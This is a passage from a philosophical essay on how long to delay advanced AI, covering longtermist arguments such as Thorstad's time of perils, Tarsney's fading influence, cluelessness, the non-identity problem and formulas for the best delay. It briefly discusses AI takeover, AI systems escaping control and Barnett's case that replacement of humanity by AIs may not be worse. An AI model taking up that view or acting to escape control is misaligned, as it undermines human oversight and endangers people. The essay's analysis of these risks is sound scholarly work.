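A longtermist who favours delay can accept that permanent stagnation would be terrible and still defend a temporary pause. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to agree to temporarily pause frontier AI research, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." He wants the growth AI could bring, but thinks people must first avoid the dangers to enjoy it.

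A pause on AI also allows work on vaccines, clean energy and most other technology to continue. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves accept measures against existential risk that are sufficiently targeted and do little harm to general progress. Whether an AI pause qualifies depends on how much future progress would come from AI. If AI would soon be doing most research, a pause would slow progress in nearly every field.

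The strongest reply is that the background risk is small. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* assumes that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk, and that each year of safety research removes about one percentage point. It compares this with Ord's estimates for other dangers, which put nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each per century and all natural dangers together at about 1 in 10,000. Even with natural pandemics and other environmental damage included, a year's delay adds only about 0.003 percentage points of risk, about 300 times less than it removes.

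New technologies could add much more. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at one in six, and the risk from AI at one in ten. If the risks are independent, all the others together come to about 7% per century, or roughly 0.08% a year. This is close to the lower rate in the table above and far below 1%. Ord's figures are one philosopher's judgements, but someone who wants to hurry for the sake of the long-run future would need to explain why the other dangers are many times greater than he thinks.

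Dangerous biotechnology is the best candidate, because it could bring its own step risk. Suppose it carries a 3% risk if it arrives before superintelligence and none if superintelligence is already there to help. A delay that lets biotechnology come first must then cut the AI risk from 20% to 17.5% to keep the total risk at 20%. In the opening example, that takes less than two years of safety research.

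The less AI risk is left, the lower the background risk needed to outweigh the benefit of another year of waiting. In the opening example, the background risk must exceed about 2.4% a year to make the first year of waiting a mistake, 0.7% for the eleventh and 0.25% for the twenty-first. Ord's figures are therefore too low to count against a delay of 10 or 20 years, though they do count against a delay of a century.

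Ord's 2020 risk estimates may also be too low for the period of a pause. Bostrom warns that systems just short of advanced AI could spread the ability to make new biological weapons, or raise the stakes between rival countries enough to start a major war. A pause that began after such systems were in wide use would keep the world in a more dangerous state than the one Ord assessed.

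## The case that far-future effects cannot settle the matter

The longtermist arguments for delay and for speed both assume that what people do about AI now can change the far future greatly and in a direction they can foresee. Philosophers have raised four separate doubts about this assumption, and several of those who take the doubts seriously are sympathetic to longtermism.

### If every century is dangerous

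Many longtermists believe both that existential risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that these beliefs are in tension, because a civilisation in constant danger probably doesn't have a long future to protect.

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, this one and the next with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

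*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century this comes to 4*v*, or four centuries like the present one.

Now suppose someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and has no effect on later risk. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything expected afterwards, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

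*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, and survival is worth 5*v*, so the gain is half a century. Halving a 2% risk also gains half a century, because the smaller improvement protects a longer future. Even removing this century's risk entirely gains only one century. At 20% risk, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth five years in this model, compared with 10 million years in Bostrom's 2003 calculation.

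Thorstad tries several ways to restore the larger estimate. If the value of each century grows with the square of the time elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century when the risk is 20% per century, and about 5 million times as much when it is 0.02%. If every century has the same value, cutting the risk by a tenth in all of them, which is far more than anyone knows how to do, adds only five-ninths of a century's value at 20% risk.

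In his article on the moral mathematics of existential risk, Thorstad identifies three mistakes that inflate the usual estimates of the value of reducing it. People calculate the benefit of lowering the total risk over all future time, although their actions mostly affect the risk in their own period. They ignore the other dangers that would remain. They also assume that future populations will be as large as resources allow, although birth rates are falling in much of the world. The first mistake can be enormous, because to have even a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity must keep its average risk per century below about 1.4 in a million.

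### The time of perils

Longtermists can escape this result if risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level, a hypothesis known as the time of perils. If the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries and the safe future after it is worth *S*, the gain from cutting this century's risk becomes

*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *S*.

The first part is never worth more than a century. The second can be huge only if *N* is small and the later risk is tiny. The table shows the value, in present centuries, of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth. The top row applies Thorstad's formula to a single dangerous century, and the other rows are his own results.

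| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

*High risk, low reward* compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

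Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting safety unconvincing. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they don't explain how wisdom would cut the risk many times over. In Thorstad's example, international unity might lead a country with a twentieth of the world's people to act for all of them, but this would give it at most 20 times as much reason to prevent a global disaster, far less than the hypothesis needs. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural risks are a tiny part of Ord's total, and a colony on Mars would be little protection against a hostile superintelligence. Thorstad also doubts the suggestion from Aschenbrenner and Trammell's economic models that growing wealth will buy enough safety, partly because governments may spend far too little on it.

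The best reply for the AI debate, which Thorstad explicitly leaves aside, is that the danger from advanced AI may occur only once. If humanity survives it, a superintelligence might then protect us from all other threats. That would put us in the top row of the table, where later risk is very low. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years comes from an extreme version of this case, in which nothing threatens humanity afterwards.

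The reply works only if AI is a one-off step and other risks also fall. If engineered pandemics and wars continue to carry a 20% risk per century, a successful AI launch still secures only about five centuries on average.

The time of perils also matters less for how long to delay than for which cause to choose. Suppose the dangers other than AI carry a 20% risk per century, and all the value comes after launch. The best wait in the opening example is then about 22 years, whether a successful launch ends those dangers forever or leaves them unchanged. In both cases, each year of waiting loses about 0.2% of a successful launch's value. Ending the dangers makes the launch worth vastly more, but it raises the gain and the loss from waiting in the same proportion. With Ord's figures for the other risks, about 7% per century, the best wait is 32 years.

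Thorstad's model can undermine the claim that a dollar spent reducing existential risk does far more good than a dollar spent reducing poverty, without much weakening the case for a two-decade delay.

His model also assumes that we know the later risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, objects that we should be unsure of it, and quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that humanity will or won't survive a billion years. When we are unsure, the lower risks have more effect on how long we should expect humanity to last. At a risk of 0.1% a year humanity would last 1,000 years on average, and at 0.01% it would last 10,000. Someone who finds both rates equally plausible should expect 5,500 years, the same as for a constant risk of about 0.018% a year.

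### Influence that fades

The effects of a successful attempt to improve the future may not last. A treaty can collapse, and a civilisation saved from one catastrophe can be destroyed by the next. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney (2023) models this by assuming a constant yearly chance of an event that cancels whatever difference we made.

If people today prevent humanity's extinction, two kinds of event would cancel the benefit. One is a later extinction. The other is the arrival of another civilisation that would have taken our place anyway, perhaps from another star or from a new intelligent species on Earth.

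Let *p* be the amount by which an action raises the chance of survival, *v* the value of civilisation per year and *q* the yearly rate of cancelling events. The chance that nothing has cancelled the effect after *t* years is e to the power −*qt*. If civilisation stays on Earth at its present size, and the future has no fixed end, the expected benefit is

*p* × *v* × ∫ exp(−*qt*) d*t* = *p* × *v*/*q*.

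At a 1% yearly rate, the benefit is at most *p* times a century of value, however long the universe lasts. At 0.01%, it is at most *p* times 10,000 years of value. If humanity spreads through space, the value at stake grows roughly with the cube of time, but the exponential decay eventually outpaces that growth.

Tarsney tests this on a donor with $1 million. Giving the money to health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The alternative is to fund work on existential risk, and Tarsney deliberately makes a very pessimistic estimate of what that work can achieve. He assumes that if all of humanity worked only on existential risk for a thousand years, it would raise its chance of surviving that long by just one percentage point. The donor's share of that effort would raise the chance by two in 100 trillion.

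On these assumptions, if humanity settles space, the money does more good when spent on existential risk as long as cancelling events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. If humanity stays on Earth, they must happen less often than about once every 80 million years, which is a demanding requirement. But the Earth-bound result depends heavily on the pessimistic assumptions. If the grant raises the chance of survival by one in ten billion and future civilisation produces 100 times as much value per year, one cancelling event every 170 years is rare enough.

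Tarsney then allows for uncertainty by assigning a one-in-a-thousand chance to humanity settling space and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance to cancelling events being as rare as one in a million years. Work on existential risk then has about 47 times the expected value of the health programmes. Adding small chances of faster spacecraft and of vast numbers of minds running on computers raises the factor to 160 billion.

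He concludes that the challenge is serious but "not fatal" to longtermism. People willing to maximize expected value in every case should still put the far future first, though on some reasonable views of the world they would be relying on minuscule probabilities of astronomical benefits. He also suggests that longtermists may have more reason to think in thousands or millions of years than in billions.

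Fading matters much less for a decision about when to launch advanced AI than for a single grant, because the decision changes the odds by much more. In the opening example, the first year of waiting raises the chance of survival by two percentage points. By the Earth-bound formula, that is worth more than a year of the world's well-being if cancelling events happen less often than about once every 50 years. For the twenty-first year of waiting to be worth that much, they would have to happen less often than about once every 400 years.

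Much depends on what the delay achieves. Tarsney expects preventing extinction to have longer-lasting effects than reforming institutions or changing values, since later generations can more easily undo a reform, or make it themselves if we fail to. A pause that leads to better AI laws but leaves the risk of extinction unchanged could therefore lose most of its effect within a century or two. If a rival launches an unsafe system the year after a careful developer's pause ends, the pause may achieve nothing.

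### Not knowing which way the effects go

Even if our influence on the far future does not fade, we may not know whether it is good or bad, a problem called cluelessness. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. Sparing her looks plainly right, but she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Lenman argues that if the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, we have almost no idea which acts are right.

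Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that many unknown effects needn't worry us. Delaying AI by five years would change which people meet and have children, and one of those children might become a tyrant, but launching now might just as easily produce one. We have no reason to think either more likely, so the possibilities cancel out when we calculate expected value.

Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where there are real reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Delaying AI looks like a clear example. It gives safety researchers and governments more time, but it also prolongs exposure to the other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* adds that a war could make AI more dangerous, as could a "hardware overhang", a stock of powerful computers that lets AI advance abruptly once development resumes. Improvements in human intelligence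 during the wait could make it safer. These effects are not symmetrical, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

We can represent this kind of doubt with a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose a ten-year pause would cut the AI risk from 20% to 7%, a reduction of 13 percentage points, but the evidence on wars, rivals and other dangers only narrows the risk it would add elsewhere to between 1 and 20 points. The pause could then do anything from lowering total risk by 12 points to raising it by 7. Under a common rule for such cases, one option is better only if it comes out ahead across the whole range, and neither the pause nor the launch does.

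This doesn't make the two options equal. If they were, a slightly more effective pause would be the better option. But if the pause cut the AI risk by one more point, the range would run from 13 points better to 6 worse, and the rule still wouldn't settle the choice. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen uses such ranges to argue that we may not even know whether giving to a malaria charity does more good overall than giving to one that grants wishes to sick children.

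In recent online writing, Anthony DiGiovanni has extended the problem to possibilities that nobody has thought of. *From cluelessness to clarity with a different question* applies his argument to the choice between pausing AI and continuing, and reports that he thinks we often understand the consequences with too little certainty to justify a decision made impartially for everyone's long-term good. It proposes choosing the option whose unavoidable harms are less bad. That returns to the precautionary principle, which helps little when both options could end in catastrophe.

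A participant in the discussion of *I can't conveniently assume good and bad unknown unknowns 'cancel out'* argues that people should act on their current best guess about where longer thought would lead, since longer thought makes probabilities more precise. On this view, a person is clueless only if more thinking couldn't move the guess away from 50%. *Should you go with your best guess* questions whether rationality requires such precise beliefs. A guess about where further thought would lead may be as imprecise as the beliefs it is meant to replace.

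A better reply is that some long-run effects have a fairly clear direction. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to destroy humanity, few people would say they had no idea whether deflecting it was good for the future. Much the same is true of a cheap safety test that almost certainly lowers the risk from an AI system. The long-run effects of a 30-year worldwide halt are much harder to judge, because a halt would change the balance of power between countries, the growth of other technologies and the kind of institutions that control AI. Cluelessness is therefore a stronger objection to long delays than to quick safety work.

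Uncertainty about far-future effects is as much a problem for the longtermist case for speed as for the case for caution, because someone who can't tell whether delay helps the far future can't tell whether haste does either. One response is to set aside the effects that nobody can judge and decide based on the rest. The decision would then depend mostly on the interests of people alive today, including their interest in not dying in a failed launch of advanced AI.

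### Small chances of enormous futures

Even if the direction of the effect is clear, some people object to basing a decision on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. A thought experiment called Pascal's mugging illustrates the objection. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to repay you with trillions of happy years. You don't believe him, but however small you think the chance is that he will keep his promise, he can promise enough happy years to give the deal a higher expected value than keeping your wallet.

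Refusing to reason this way has problems too. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, which seems a good trade. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and keeps multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by a thousandth with each trade. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10 to the power 50,000 years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

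Each trade looks like an improvement, but the whole series looks disastrous. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value risky prospects must accept at least one of three unattractive conclusions:

- A reckless theory gives up any certain benefit, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough one.
- A timid theory sometimes refuses to accept even a slight drop in probability, no matter how much larger the benefit becomes.
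- A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

Ordinary expected-value reasoning is reckless if there is no limit to how much value an outcome can have. It also implies that any chance of an infinite benefit outweighs any certain finite benefit. The natural way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value, so that making a benefit bigger adds almost nothing once it is near the limit. But this can make our choices depend on events far away in space or time that we cannot affect, because those events may determine how close the world already is to the limit.

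Another option is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Petra Kosonen argues in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* that this need not defeat longtermism. One difficulty is deciding whether to count an individual's probability of making a difference or a group's. A single vote almost never decides a national election, but if a million voters each round their influence down to zero and stay home, their side can lose.

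The same distinction matters for AI. On the figures Greaves and MacAskill use, a $100 gift to AI safety has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe. But in the opening example, a government or leading developer choosing a launch date changes the risk by whole percentage points. If the risk is anywhere near 20%, refusing to wait because of a dislike of long shots would be a mistake. Thorstad, who thinks leading arguments that AI will seek power fail to establish such a danger, could reasonably put the probability much lower.

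The case for delay depends on the chance that humanity's future will be very long, as well as on the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose a year's delay cuts the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, and humanity has a 1% chance of lasting a billion years if it avoids one. The delay then has a one in 5,000 chance of securing such a future, and people buy insurance against less likely events. If the chance of a billion-year future were one in a billion, the case for waiting a century would look much more like Pascal's mugging.

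A shorter delay doesn't need the long shot, since even a 300-year future was enough to justify waiting 17 years in the opening example.

### What survives on each side

The possibility that every century is dangerous weakens proposals for very long delays the most. If the risk from dangers other than AI stays at 20% per century, the best delay falls from 160 years to about 22. This possibility also weakens the longtermist argument for speed, since preventing a nuclear war or permanent stagnation would then save a few centuries rather than millions of years.

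Fading influence weakens the longtermist cases for both delay and speed. It most weakens the case for plans whose benefits later generations could easily reverse or achieve for themselves, such as a pause meant mainly to improve institutions or a faster launch meant only to bring growth forward. Cluelessness is an equally strong objection to confident far-future claims on either side. The objection to tiny probabilities does little to weaken the case for a delay of a decade or two when the AI risk is 20%, but it is a good reason to distrust the case for delaying a century to avoid a small risk to an unlikely billion-year future.

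These doubts don't affect the calculation based on the lives of people alive today, which supported waiting about eight years, assuming realistic death rates.

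## Uncertainty about who future people will be and what they would want

People alive today can say how much risk they would accept from an AI launch in return for longer lives. People living in 2500 can't, and some critics think this is reason enough to leave them out of the decision. Calling their interests "uncertain" can mean four things, which affect the case for caution differently:

- Nobody knows whether these people will exist.
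- Nobody knows which people they will be, because the decision about AI affects who comes into existence.
- Nobody knows what they will value.
- Nobody knows whether their lives will be good.

### People who may never exist

Someone who thinks a future population has a one-in-ten chance of existing can give its interests a tenth of the weight, as longtermist calculations already do. The fact that people do not exist yet is a poor reason to ignore them entirely. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit gives the example of a man who leaves a trap on his land that maims a five-year-old ten years later. The man is to blame even though the child did not exist when he left the trap. *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter* adds that governments could hardly plan schools or flood defences if they counted only people already born.

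Future people can also matter without having equal weight. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, calls them "expected persons", people who are likely enough to exist that they have rights against us now. He compares them to the dead, whose wishes we can respect although they no longer exist. But he thinks their rights are weaker than those of people alive today, other things being equal. His view supports longtermism, but not its strong version. On his view, it would be wrong for a developer to endanger future people for a trivial gain, but a dying patient's claim to treatment would weigh more than a similar claim by someone who might live in 2500.

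### Different people either way

Suppose developing AI quickly makes the next two centuries slightly richer but leaves such weak safeguards that an accident in 2250 kills thousands of people. Developing it slowly would prevent the accident. Parfit describes a similar choice between two energy policies, one of which leads to a catastrophe two centuries later.

The people who die in 2250 would probably never have existed if AI had developed slowly. A child conceived a month later is a different child, and small changes in people's lives alter when they conceive. Parfit mentions the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early and so changed when thousands of children were conceived. Advanced AI would change where people work, where they live and whom they meet. After two centuries, perhaps nobody alive would have existed under both fast and slow AI development.

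The victims therefore can't say that slower development would have been better for them, provided their lives were worth living despite the accident. Likewise, people in the slow future can't complain that faster development would have given them better medicine. Parfit calls this the non-identity problem. It doesn't affect the complaints of people alive when the decision is made, so someone who thinks an act is wrong only if it is worse for someone would decide almost entirely on present people's interests.

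Parfit tests that position with two medical programmes. One treats pregnant women for a condition that would disable the children they are carrying. The other warns women with a temporary condition to wait two months before conceiving, so that they have different children without the disability. Each would mean 1,000 fewer disabled children a year, but only the first would benefit particular children who would otherwise have been disabled. Parfit considers the programmes equally worthwhile. If he is right, the deaths in 2250 count just as heavily against fast development as they would if the same people existed either way.

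Other philosophers accept a weaker version, in which harm to future people counts for less when those people owe their existence to the harmful choice. David Boonin goes further and argues that such choices are not wrong, though he grants that they can make the world much worse. He compares them to keeping money that could have saved a distant child, which many people think is not wrong. He admits that his conclusion is hard to believe when the choice kills tens of thousands of people for a slightly higher standard of living.

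An appeal to rights also faces a problem. Parfit (2017) compares two women in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*. Any child Sarah has will live only to 40. Clare will also have a child who lives only to 40 if she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will have a different child who will live to 80. Most people think that Clare should wait and that Sarah does nothing wrong by having a child. Since both women would treat their actual child in the same way, that child's rights can't explain the difference.

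Parfit's own solution is that people can benefit from existing even though never existing would not have harmed them. An outcome is then in one way worse than another if the people in it benefit less than the people in the other would have. He applies this to a treatment that lets everyone live for a thousand years but leaves them unable to have children. A thousand years is close to the lifespan Bostrom assumes after a successful launch. Parfit thinks that ending human history this way would probably be very much worse than humanity surviving, because survival would benefit later people so much.

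The medical programmes can't establish that larger claim, because both produce the same number of children. A person can agree with Parfit about the programmes and still deny that the world is better with more people in it. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, defends a similar position. He thinks the suffering in a future life can require us not to create it, while the happiness only helps to make creating it permissible. His view supports careful AI development if that would mean less suffering in the lives that follow, but it doesn't imply a duty to create trillions of happy people. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* argues against such views and concludes that governments and individuals should do more to prevent human extinction this century.

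The non-identity problem is a serious difficulty for anyone who explains duties to the future as duties not to make particular people worse off. It does little to weaken the usual longtermist argument, which compares how good outcomes are, whether or not any particular person is made worse off.

### Values nobody can foresee

A rich Christian in 1300 who wanted to help people living seven centuries later might have paid monks to pray for their souls. Many of those people would have preferred a forest or a library. If we know as little about what people in 2700 will want, delaying AI for a long time for their benefit could be just as misguided.

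The usual reply is that some things are useful whatever one values. A person who wants to worship, paint or study mathematics has to be alive and have some freedom to choose. The donor in 1300 could not have predicted modern tastes, but preventing a plague would have been a good guess. Parfit's example of a surgeon who saves an unconscious patient from blindness also applies, though he used it for a different purpose. The surgeon can't ask what the patient wants, but can operate without knowing much about the patient's tastes.

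Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose too, and advanced AI might provide both sooner if developers hurried. But getting them sooner matters mostly to people living in the next few decades. It would make little difference to someone alive in 2700 whether AI had cured cancer in 2035 or 2055, whereas a permanent dictatorship established in 2035 could determine their whole life.

So ignorance of future values weakens the case for caution in one respect, because it is a good objection to using a pause to settle what future people should believe or how they should live. But it also strengthens the case against launching a system that would settle such questions permanently, because it raises the option value of leaving them open.

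However, this reply explains only what to do for future people if they exist, not why they should exist. Extinction would not frustrate the preferences of people who never exist, because they have none. Future people's preferences may also depend on the AI we build. For example, a system that raised children to love obedience would satisfy them by keeping them obedient. A satisfied population in 2700 would then be weak evidence that we had chosen well.

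### Whether survival would be good

The longtermist argument assumes that humanity's survival is good on average. Parfit thinks pessimism about this was fairly plausible in earlier centuries, when most people suffered a great deal, but he expects our successors to be able to prevent most suffering. They might not do so, however, and people might even use advanced AI to create enormous numbers of digital minds and treat them badly.

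If survival is less good than people hope, the best delay stays the same, just as it does when the future population is smaller. It changes only if survival is worth nothing or less on average. If a good future is worth 100 units and a terrible one is worth −1,000, the average falls to zero when the chance of a terrible future, given survival, reaches about 9%.

On some views of value, even a tiny chance of a terrible future would make survival bad on average. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers a view on which a happy, just society of a hundred billion people is already close to the best possible future, while suffering grows worse in proportion to the number who suffer. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach, so if the chance that someone will fill them all with misery is more than about one in 10²², survival is bad on average and human extinction might be an improvement. Few people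 would accept that conclusion, which depends on a tiny chance of an enormous outcome, as Pascal's mugging does.

Even a pessimist about the future has reason to be careful with AI. A failed AI launch that killed every human might leave a civilisation of AIs that could suffer, so human extinction would not guarantee an end to suffering. However, a pessimist would aim to make the worst futures less likely rather than to make survival more likely.

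### AI successors

Matthew Barnett also argues against utilitarians who favour delay. He contrasts an asteroid that destroyed all complex life, which would leave the universe empty, with AIs that replaced humanity, which could go on to build a civilisation across the galaxy. If the AIs' lives were as good as human lives, an impartial utilitarian would have no reason to prefer a human future, because utilitarians count well-being equally whatever the species and whether the mind is biological or artificial. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species.

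He does not deny that human extinction would be terrible for the people it killed. But he points out that every generation dies and leaves the world to others, and he doubts that replacement by AIs would be much worse than replacement by our descendants. He also accepts that a utilitarian could consistently favour delay by arguing that AIs would not be conscious, or would have worse values than humans, but he complains that advocates of delay rarely provide evidence for either claim.

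Barnett's asteroid comparison is effective against anyone who equates human extinction with the loss of all future value. Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include AIs. *Beyond Existential Risk* similarly argues that people who care only about the survival of some civilisation descended from ours would have little reason to work on keeping AI under control, because a civilisation of AIs would satisfy them.

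How much the argument weakens the case for delay depends on how good the AIs' future would be. The table uses the opening example again and assumes that the catastrophe is always replacement by AIs.

| Value of the AIs' future compared with a human-led one | Best wait, billion-year future | Best wait, 1,000-year future |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 153 years | 22 years |
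| 90% | 138 years | 7 years |
| 99% | 116 years | None |
| 100% or more | None | None |

Barnett's argument therefore requires the AIs' lives to be at least very nearly as valuable as the human-led alternative if the future is vast, but they could be much less valuable if it is shorter.

The first difficulty is that AI successors might not be conscious. Barnett notes that several leading theories, including functionalism, explain consciousness by what a system does or computes, so a machine could have it. But functionalism doesn't imply that every capable AI is conscious, and critics reply that a system that pursues goals may still lack preferences that matter morally. Soares thinks an AI takeover would most likely produce a universe with little or no conscious experience. If there is a 20% chance that the successors would feel nothing, their future would have to be 25% better than a human-led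 one in the other cases to be as good on average.

Barnett argues that AIs will not be a random sample of possible minds, because developers train them on human writing and for human purposes. He thinks we don't know whether their values would be better or worse by utilitarian standards, so we should suspend judgement instead of treating delay as the default. His critics reply that children share our genes and culture and so are much more likely than AIs to care about what we care about. Barnett objects that this makes human values the standard without argument, and asks how the same reasoning would sound with "North American values" in place of human values.

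A better reply compares different AI successors. If humanity keeps control, it can still create digital minds, and can take time to learn which are conscious and what makes their lives go well. One of Barnett's critics expects AIs that seized power after a failed launch to be less worthy successors than those a careful society would choose. That seems plausible, though it assumes that the careful society would treat AIs well. Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad argue in *AI alignment vs AI ethical treatment* that if AIs deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both losing control of them and mistreating them. If they are right, a pause that produced only better methods of control could make the future safer for humans but worse for AIs.

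People who aren't utilitarians can say that they want humanity to continue. One critic compares them to a couple who would rather have a baby than a robot. The couple's choice wrongs no robot, because the robot never exists. Barnett doubts that the wish for humanity to continue is very strong. He expects most people to prefer a century of utopia for everyone, followed by a painless end and a takeover by sentient aliens, to two years of agony followed by a new human population. He is probably right, but his example sets humanity's survival against torture for everyone alive, so it shows only that people don't value the species above everything else. They could still value it enough to wait several years for AI.

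### Better and worse ways to survive

The comparison between different successors also applies to human-led futures, since some would be much better than others. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, pointed out that Bostrom's reasoning shows that the long-term future is important, but not that preventing existential catastrophe is the best way to improve it. A smaller change could also matter enormously if it lasted. Beckstead calls lasting changes in how the future unfolds "trajectory changes". His historical examples include the framing of the United States Constitution, which could easily have been written differently and has been difficult to change since. Inventing the light bulb is not a good example, because somebody else would soon have done it.

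In a later essay, *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, Beckstead argues that if humanity survives, the importance of a good trajectory grows roughly in proportion to the number of people it affects. Someone can accept this without holding the total view, but they still need an answer to the non-identity problem, since different trajectories contain different people.

*Beyond Existential Risk* makes the idea precise. Let *P*₀ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe without some policy and *K*₀ the average value of the future if humanity avoids it, and let *P*₁ and *K*₁ be the same quantities with the policy. If a catastrophe is worth nothing, the policy adds

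(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀).

The first term is the gain from a better chance of survival, and the second is the gain from a better future given survival. For example, a world government might cut the risk of extinction from bioweapons from 1% to zero, but permanently make the future 5% worse through authoritarian control. If the future is otherwise worth 100 units, creating this government would gain 1 unit from survival and lose 5 from quality, yet it would still be the right choice under Bostrom's maxipok rule.

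A pause on AI can fail in the same way. In the opening example, waiting ten years raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 93%. But if enforcing the pause required institutions that permanently made the future more than 14% worse, launching immediately would be better. Waiting can also be justified when there is no risk of extinction, if it improves the quality of the future. In a billion-year future, a lasting improvement of 1% is worth a delay of about 10 million years.

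Bostrom replied to Beckstead that one can always make a principle safer by weakening it, until it amounts to "do what is best" and guides nobody. He thinks existential risk is a useful guide if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and he suggests that many sufficiently good civilisations would eventually approach the best path. He grants that if futures vary continuously, people will need a more complicated calculation.

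*Beyond Existential Risk* doubts that good civilisations would converge in this way. An immortal dictator could learn what is right and not care, or avoid learning it. Very rich people might spend most of their wealth on moral causes once they had satisfied their own wants, but they could spend it on temples to the wrong god. Different groups might divide up space, with some using their shares well and others badly, producing a future of intermediate value.

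Lock-in could also prevent improvements from fading. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking each copy against the original, and whoever first settled a star system might be able to defend it permanently. Forethought considers this kind of lock-in at least as likely this century as extinction. The claim that improvements in quality would last for a billion years depends on this estimate, which is a judgement rather than a measurement.

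### What caution should aim at

If the quality of the future matters as much as survival, researchers should use extra time to study which AIs can suffer, as well as how to prevent loss of control. Governments would need to decide how to treat those AIs and how to stop any one company or country from using advanced AI to rule permanently. A developer could have good reason to delay launching even a system that reliably obeyed its owner, if the owner wanted to become a dictator.

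Some irreversible decisions can be delayed even if AI development continues. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and treaties that lapse unless countries renew them. These measures would leave medical uses of AI largely unaffected, so they would do much less harm to people alive today than a general halt to AI development. They would not help if an AI system escaped control.

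Forethought also suggests trying to give better moral views more influence before people settle space. That requires far more confidence about what future people ought to value, and every faction is likely to think its own views are the better ones. Preventing any single faction from deciding for everyone requires less foresight, although a permanent rule against it would also bind people who had no say in it.

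## How the best length of delay depends on whose lives count

So far, the best delay in the opening example has ranged from eight months to 160 years, partly because the calculations changed the facts along with the moral view. To see the effect of the moral view alone, we can keep the facts about the launch the same and change only whose lives count. In every case, the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and a successful launch ends all other dangers to humanity.

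### One formula, two death rates

On the total view, the future after a successful launch could be so valuable that almost nothing before it affects the decision. The developer should then maximise the chance of getting there. Damon Binder worked out this case in 2021, in a model that weighs the step risk of launching against the state risk of waiting. Let *h* be the yearly background risk, *p*₀ the AI risk today and *r* the rate at which safety research lowers it, which is 0.105 here. The chance that humanity survives both a wait of *t* years and the launch is

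exp(−*ht*) × [1 − *p*₀ exp(−*rt*)].

Another year of waiting raises the chance that the launch succeeds, but lowers the chance that anyone is left to launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the first change is larger in proportion than the second. They are equal when

*t** = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*h* + *r*) / *h*],

and the AI risk at that point is *h*/(*h* + *r*), however high it was at the start.

Binder's formula is nearly the same as the one Bostrom uses for people alive today. If a successful launch ended all deaths, the only difference would be that Bostrom's formula uses the yearly chance that a person dies, while Binder's uses the yearly chance that humanity dies out. So when people with different moral views disagree about timing, they mostly disagree about which of these two rates to use.

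The table compares the results. The figures are new calculations from the two formulas, and neither Binder nor Bostrom published this comparison.

| Whose lives count | Yearly rate assumed | Best wait | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who might ever live (total view) | Background risk of 0.01% | 51 years | 0.1% |
| Everyone who might ever live (total view) | Background risk of 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% |
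| Everyone who might ever live (total view) | Background risk of 1% | 8 years | 8.7% |
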